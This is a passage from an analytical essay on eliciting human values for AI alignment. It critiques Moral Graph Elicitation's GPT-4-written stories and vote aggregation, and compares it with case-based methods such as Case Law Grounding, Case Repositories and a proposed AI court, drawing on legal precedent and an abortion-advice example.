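The edge from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" has the context "When motivation is an issue". To prepare the vote, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 build a story in stages. It first wrote that both values were really about achievement and personal growth. It then wrote that someone moving to the second value had come to understand that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone. Next it described how policies on the old card would change. For example, the person would now find role models among curious people as well as disciplined ones. Finally, it turned these notes into a short first-person story.

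The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants read the story with the two cards and judged whether the narrator had become wiser.

The story has no child, parent or homework in it. The narrator is free to spend hours on astronomy, while the ten-year-old is in trouble for spending hours on something he enjoys. A participant could easily think that the narrator had become wiser and that the boy needs a strict limit on his computer time. Another could agree about the narrator but want the boy's parent to leave him alone, and both would vote for the edge.

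The story also presents only one side's case. The designers wrote the prompts to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They wanted participants to judge whether the second value clarifies the first or balances it with other concerns, not just which one they preferred. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the votes vulnerable to the model's biases, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. In future they might use real changes of mind from participants' interviews.

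In the meantime, the researchers could have GPT-4 write the opposite story, about someone who took up a new hobby every month and never got far, until a daily routine with a telescope taught them more astronomy than enthusiasm ever had. They could then show each story to half of the voters. If most voters in both groups thought the narrator had become wiser, the original edge would mainly be evidence that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories.

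Some edges probably depend less on the story. ChatGPT often answered contested questions with a bulleted list of viewpoints. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants thought it wiser to help people find mentors or explore the options, and wiser still to help them think critically about the various perspectives. People on both sides of the abortion debate can want ChatGPT to do this, and it is a clear reason not to answer with a bulleted list.

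### A ruling on priority, or an overruling?

A court that decides between competing reasons rules on which takes priority. When the imaginary panel ranked the boy's undone homework above his programming, the programming still counted in his favour and could have outweighed a weaker reason.

An edge sets aside the less wise value for a whole class of conversations, rather than outweighing it on one set of facts, because the wiser value is supposed to make it unnecessary in that context. This is more like overruling a precedent, but only in one area of law. When a court overrules a precedent, though, some people who would have lost now win. If a court overruled *Balfour v Balfour*, wives could sue on promises like Mr Balfour's. Adding an edge changes no earlier results, because the graph doesn't contain any.

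An edge also doesn't rank the facts of a case. Even if everyone agrees that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue, the panel's question about homework and programming is still open, because both the programming and a question the boy asked about his homework may be signs of curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues also allow for values that show how to balance two others, such as when to put honesty before tact. A card that did this would come closer to a ruling on priority, but it would have to specify when each value takes priority, and a list of things to attend to has no obvious place for that.

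The designers might prefer a different legal comparison, to cases where a court keeps an old result but gives a better reason for it. That is close to what they mean when they say a wiser value clarifies what was important about the other one all along. A court that does this can check itself, because the new reason must still support the old result.

The abortion interview shows why the check matters. Participants ranked a value called "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" above "Religious Adherence". Klingefjord and colleagues say that under the first value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. The interviewed participant's verdict was that the girl should not have an abortion. But if she prays about it and her conscience permits one, a ChatGPT that follows the higher-ranked value has no reason to discourage her.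 The new value therefore allows the opposite of the participant's verdict rather than explaining that verdict better. Many people will think that an improvement, but a court that did the same would have to admit that it had changed the law.

### How much agreement the edges show

The designers have published two accounts of the voting, and they differ. In the earlier one, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes four possible answers about each story: the person became wiser, became less wise, moved to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the voter is unsure. It drops an edge if a substantial minority thinks the change goes the other way. It also drops edges with high entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

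H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

where each p is the share of voters who gave one of the four answers, and an answer that nobody gave adds nothing. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if the votes divide equally.

In the later account, Klingefjord and colleagues list three answers (yes, no and not sure) and require only that a majority consider one value wiser. If 80% of voters on an edge answer "wiser", 10% "parallel" and 10% "unsure", H is about 0.9. If 55% on another answer "wiser", 5% "less wise", 20% "parallel" and 20% "unsure", H is about 1.6. Both edges have a majority, but the stricter test might reject the second, depending on where the Institute set its limit.

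The earlier account has 71 candidate edges, while the later one has 100 finished edges. A looser test of agreement can't alone explain the increase, because only 71 edges had enough votes for the Institute to consider them. The later count must include edges with fewer votes, include votes that came in afterwards, or count differently, for example by counting the same pair of values separately in two contexts.

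The two accounts report similar rates of disagreement. The Institute dropped two contested edges, about 3% of its candidate edges, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that they had to leave about 4% of conflicts unresolved. They also found one small cycle, in which the votes led from one value to another and back to the first, and they ignored its edges.

These low figures show that voters seldom opposed each other, but not that nearly everyone agreed, because a voter who is unsure doesn't count as opposing the edge. The 500 participants judged three stories each, so there were at most 1,500 votes, or an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 edges. The voters on an edge also weren't a random sample of the 500, because the system chose stories to match each participant's own concerns.

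The ranking also passes votes along from card to card, so participants' votes can help a value they have never seen. This can bring out a value that few people would have thought of. "Informed Autonomy" rose in the ranking as Klingefjord and colleagues added more edges, but slipped slightly in a simple count of direct votes. But a card can also reach the top through separate majorities, much as the safety device got a majority on every condition but no votes for the purchase. The designers assume that people who accept each step would accept the whole chain, and say this seems to hold for at least one step.

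As evidence for that, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants thought their own value was fairly placed. In an appendix, they describe the same figure more strongly, as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But participants can think their value was fairly placed without preferring the winning one, just as a losing candidate can think the count was fair and still believe they should have won.

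If the participant in the abortion interview was among the 89%, she may have come to think that personal conscience matters more than adherence, or she may have accepted that other people voted differently. The chatbot's assurance that her card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone else gave her another reason to be content. If she remembered it, the card's position in the graph would hardly have mattered to her.

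## Storing verdicts and comparison cases with the values

MGE keeps what people think matters but not what they decided. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) does the reverse. It describes a way of making contested decisions, such as whether to delete a comment from an online forum, using only a collection of past cases and their outcomes. The collection contains no values or reasons. If the method works well, reasons may matter less than lawyers suppose, and the simplest way to fix a values card would be to store a verdict with it.

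### Deciding from outcomes alone

When a new comment comes in, a program compares its embedding with those of past comments and retrieves the 15 closest in meaning. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or as a case that doesn't apply. Neither has to explain the choice, because Chen and Zhang wanted to avoid the work of writing arguments. The program adopts the most common outcome among the precedents. If moderators removed three of the precedents and kept one, the new comment is removed.

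Marking a case as inapplicable is a form of distinguishing. A court that distinguishes every precedent is free to decide as it thinks best, but if the decider here rejects all 15 cases, the program follows whichever is closest to the new comment.

Chen and Zhang tried the method on two kinds of decision. Members of three Reddit forums judged whether comments should stay up, and paid crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. A judgment about a comment counted as accurate if it matched what the forum's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating if it matched the average from an earlier group of similar people. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written rules, which were either the forum's published guidelines or a list adapted from the earlier raters' instructions. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since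 overtaken, make the decisions both ways.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with past cases than with rules.

| Whose decisions they had to match | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Crowd workers who had seen toxic posts and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
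| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, though some of the human results are based on judgments of only 10 r/Coronavirus comments and 20 r/Games comments. The test also favors using past cases, because moderators have habits they never write down, and a sample of their decisions shows those habits better than published guidelines do. That is an advantage if the aim is to decide as the moderators do. But if the moderators are unfair to newcomers, a decider who follows their precedents will be unfair too, and those unfair decisions will score well on the test.

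Chen and Zhang also tested whether precedents have to be binding to improve accuracy. After marking the cases, participants gave their own decision, which could differ from the precedents they had marked. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not detectably more accurate than decisions made from rules. The same people had read the same cases, so the improvement came from holding them to the outcomes of the precedents. They evidently weren't just marking cases that supported a verdict they had already reached, or their free decisions would have been as accurate as the ones bound by precedent.

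The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their disputes. The free decisions beat the rules by 20 points there, but the binding ones brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect this happened because the forum tolerates doubtful posts.

A values card is like the precedents in the free condition, because a rater considers it and then decides. If the pattern in the other four groups holds for chatbot replies, adding a few past cases to a card as illustrations might have little effect unless the developer also requires the model to follow them.

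### What a reason adds to the outcome

One of the comments in Chen and Zhang's study invites readers to join a chat server for a game. Suppose the moderators removed it, and a user later answers a question about where to report a bug by linking to the developer's official chat server. This reply should probably stay if the moderators removed the earlier comment because it was an advertisement, but it should go if they removed it because the forum bans links to outside chat servers. The collection has only the text of the earlier comment and the word "remove", so whoever marks the precedents has to guess the reason.

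In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo recalls an example of Hart's that makes the same point. A father takes off his hat on entering a church, to teach his son to do the same. The boy can't tell from watching which features of the act to copy, and he may think it matters which hand his father used. Caputo finds this gap in current work on case-based AI. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and a model that has only the cases has no basis for determining which similarities matter. He therefore wants developers to give models ways of reasoning about cases along with the cases, and wants the public to give reasons and debate them.

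There is also an argument for leaving reasons out. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) explains that on Sunstein's view, the justification for a decision matters less than the decision. A court that announces a general principle risks suppressing the views of those who reject it. The meaning of a decision also becomes less vague as later decisions narrow it. If the moderators keep the link to the official server, readers learn that the forum doesn't ban every such link, even though nobody has written down a reason.

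Both arguments are right, and the balance between them depends on how many cases there are and how well they are chosen. For the imaginary panel that ruled on the ten-year-old's computer time, a bare verdict settled three of the nine possible combinations of facts, while a rule that named only his undone homework settled six. But the panel could have settled the same six without a rule by also advising a limit for a boy who differed from the first only in sleeping well. Any boy with undone homework would then have at least as strong a case for a limit as this second boy, whether the reasons against it were programming, online friends or both.

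One well-chosen verdict can therefore replace a reason, at least when the facts are as clear-cut as these, but a random one usually can't. If the panel's next case had involved another boy just like the first, the verdict would have settled nothing new. A busy forum can make up for this by deciding many cases, since its moderators do so every day. MGE's trial had three scenarios, so its designers would need reasons, carefully chosen extra cases, or both.

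Researchers could easily run a direct test of what reasons add by attaching a sentence of explanation to half of the stored cases and seeing whether people and models then decide new cases more accurately. Chen and Zhang mention fuller reasoning by analogy as a way to improve their method, but tested only the version without it.

### Varying a case on purpose

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to produce the extra cases. Their example is a chatbot that gives legal advice. They began with 33 "seed" cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

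The researchers then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered five types of reply: a warning that the question violates the chatbot's content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They explained which types were appropriate and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these "key dimensions" included where it operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

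Next, GPT-4 rewrites each case, changing one dimension at a time. Feng and colleagues print three versions of the game company's question, in which the advertisers collect no data, collect data and keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Crowd workers rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of reply would be, and they can correct the rewritten cases. A finished entry in the repository contains a case and a judgment about which replies suit it.

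A key dimension is rather like an attentional policy. "Involvement of minors" tells a reader what to look at but not which way it counts. The reader can learn the direction from the repository because people judge the case with and without that fact. If crowd workers accept a specific answer when all the players are adults but prefer a follow-up question when some are children, the reader can see what difference the children made.

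The owner's original question was about legal strategy in general, while all three of GPT-4's rewritten versions ask specifically about privacy, advertising and users' consent. If people rated the replies to a rewritten version differently from those to the original, the narrower question could be the cause. Comparing the rewritten versions with each other would be safer.

The five types of reply also leave out most of what divides people about abortion. If crowd workers rated them for the Christian girl's message, one who wants ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion and another who wants it to explain how to get one could both choose "a specific answer with facts". Their ratings would usefully show whether they think ChatGPT should commit to an answer, but not which answer they want. MGE would need verdicts on the content of the advice.

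### Whether verdicts have to come from experts

Klingefjord and colleagues object that case-based methods require someone to choose the experts in advance. Their example is an earlier version of Case Law Grounding, from 2023.

The charge doesn't fit the version Chen and Zhang published in 2025 well. They recruited Reddit users through advertisements and accepted people who said they frequented one of the three forums. They sorted crowd workers by two questions about their experience of toxic posts. None of these people needed a degree or a licence. Moderators did make the past decisions about Reddit comments, and the method takes their authority for granted, but crowd workers supplied the toxicity ratings.

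The objection is much stronger against Case Repositories. Feng and colleagues selected experts by formal qualifications, and those experts chose the dimensions along which GPT-4 varied the cases. A tenant might know that it matters whether her landlord lives in the same building, but if no lawyer at the workshop mentions it, GPT-4 has no instruction to vary it. Crowd workers can add details later, but by then the experts have shaped most of the collection.

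Caputo, who has worked with this team since writing his paper, makes the same criticism. He would drop the experts from this stage and start with principles that members of the public choose. If someone picked fairness, a language model would write a range of cases applying it, and people would judge whether each was really fair and explain why. When people who started from different principles gave the same answer to a case, developers would have found the kind of agreement Sunstein recommends. Caputo describes a similar proposal in his 2024 paper, where he concedes that it is untested and warns that a language model may write mostly typical examples and miss the unusual ones, which show where a principle stops.

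The objection therefore applies to one way of choosing which facts to vary, not to storing verdicts. MGE could ask its own 500 participants for verdicts and for the facts that would change them. A woman who had once been in the girl's position might mention a fact that no lawyer or language model had suggested, and other participants could then say whether it changed their verdicts too.

### Courts that would make the precedents

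In *Public Constitutional AI*, a law article he describes as a thought experiment, Abiri (2024) gives a more ambitious answer to who should decide. The public would help write a constitution for AI, and developers would have to train their most advanced models on it. Anyone who believed an AI system had violated the constitution could sue in an "AI Court", which would publish its rulings in a public repository.

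Abiri imagines a ruling against an AI lender that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Developers could use the ruling as a training example so that later models learn to avoid the pattern. A model could also cite the ruling when it made a decision, and a critic could reply that the new case was different or that the court had got the old one wrong. Such rulings would mostly affect future models, because retraining a model after every judgment would cost too much.

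Abiri relies on Chen and Zhang for the technical side, but their collection couldn't support the debate he wants. A critic who argues that a new loan case is different needs to know why the old case was decided as it was. A court's written opinion would usually help with that, but a stored outcome would not. The collection also doesn't rank its precedents. Each marked case gets one vote, so a considered judgment would count no more than a moderator's hasty one. According to Caputo's 2024 paper, designers still have to settle which decisions become precedents and how much weight each has relative to the others.

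A court would also hear from both sides. If a user sued because ChatGPT had pressed her to keep a baby, her lawyer would stress her age and the pressure, the developer's lawyer would stress that she had asked for religious advice, and the judge would have to explain why one side lost. An MGE participant hears from nobody on the other side, so her interviewer has to ask what that side could argue.

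### The smallest record that could do the job

An MGE interviewer could get most of what these proposals supply by attaching a short record to each values card. The record below is an illustration based on the functions of a holding, and none of the researchers has suggested it.

The record needs six fields. The first two are the scenario, which gives the facts of the case, and the verdict, which gives the result. The third lists the considerations behind the verdict and the direction of each, so that a reader knows, for example, that the boy's programming counted against a limit. The fourth lists the considerations that the verdict overcame, because without them a reader can't tell whether a later user has raised something new. The fifth states the limits, so that readers don't assume there were none. The sixth gives one altered case in which the verdict changes, because participants can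 be wrong about what moved them, and a changed verdict is evidence that doesn't depend on their explanation.

Here is the record for the participant whose interview produced "Religious Adherence", as far as the transcript allows.

| Field | What the transcript supplies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. | Filled |
| Verdict | "Don't do it." | Filled |
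| Considerations and their direction | Against an abortion: life is sacred to God, Jesus would not want it, God's law against killing has no exception for babies, and the baby feels pain and has a soul. | Filled, but with no sign of which ones were decisive |
| Considerations overcome | Nothing about the girl. The participant said that fear and concern for herself had once inclined her towards an abortion of her own. | Empty |
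| Stated limits | "Only with fellow Christians", which she said about encouraging people in their faith | Unclear for the verdict |
| Altered case in which the verdict changes | None | Empty |

The chatbot could have filled the gaps with three questions. It could have asked whether anything in the girl's situation counted in favour of an abortion. The participant might have answered that the girl's fear did but the baby's life mattered more, or that nothing did. The chatbot could also have asked whether the participant would give the same advice to a girl who wasn't a Christian, and what would have to be different for her to change her mind.

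If the participant couldn't think of anything, the chatbot could have suggested a case, as GPT-4 does for Feng and colleagues. For example, it might have asked about a girl who would probably die if the pregnancy continued. If the participant then said that ChatGPT shouldn't tell this girl not to have an abortion, a reader would know that her original verdict depended on the girl's life not being at stake. If she said "Don't do it" again, the chatbot could try one or two other changes and record that none of them changed her verdict. That record would also be useful, because it would show that her verdict applied to a wide range of cases.

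One altered case shows only one point at which the verdict stops applying, so it doesn't reveal everything that mattered. A developer who wanted to find the whole boundary would need many more cases.

Even the incomplete version is a better guide than the card. If a Muslim girl sent ChatGPT the same message, a reader of the record would see that the participant objected to encouraging other faiths, and that her claims about the baby apply as much to this girl's pregnancy as to the Christian girl's. The reader would most likely conclude that the participant would want ChatGPT to advise against the abortion without recommending Islam. That conclusion may be wrong, because the chatbot never asked her, but the reader would know what to ask.

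The card can stay, because it describes the considerations more fully than a line in a table can and the voting depends on it. The record would show what those considerations supported in one case.

### What the record would cost

The present interview takes about 15 minutes and roughly 35,000 tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. Chen and Zhang's study gives a rough idea of the extra time, since their participants judged ten cases in 30 to 45 minutes, or three to four and a half minutes each. A pregnant girl's question deserves more thought than a forum comment, and the chatbot may have to try several altered cases, so ten more minutes is a reasonable guess. For 500 participants, that adds about 83 hours. The developer could save time by asking only some participants for an altered case, or by asking in a later session, though some people wouldn't come back.

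The loss of agreement would be harder to accept. If the system kept verdicts, it could still merge the cards of people who disagree about abortion, but the node would show both sides' verdicts. On a node with six participants, four might want ChatGPT to discourage the abortion and two might not. The designers could no longer present the node as simple agreement. But they would have learned that the card doesn't settle what advice to give, which a developer ought to know before training a model on it.

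Storing verdicts would also bring back the slogans that the interview was supposed to get past, and verdicts are easier to fake than a list of things to attend to. A campaign group could tell its members to answer a question about abortion with "Don't do it" or "Her body, her choice" and to name no case that would change their minds. A developer who trained a model directly on the results would have to take a side on abortion.

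The developer could use the records more cautiously by training the model on the cards and keeping the verdicts to check its replies. If participants on both sides agreed about an altered case, such as a girl who is bleeding heavily and needs a hospital, the model would have to follow their verdict. If they disagreed, the model could help the girl think without telling her what to do, and an auditor could see from the records that neither side had asked for this compromise.

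That arrangement would preserve much of what the designers value about the cards, but it wouldn't keep politics out. The records would include a count of the Americans who want ChatGPT to talk a pregnant girl out of an abortion. Newspapers would report that count the day it came out, and both sides would have a reason to recruit participants for the next round.
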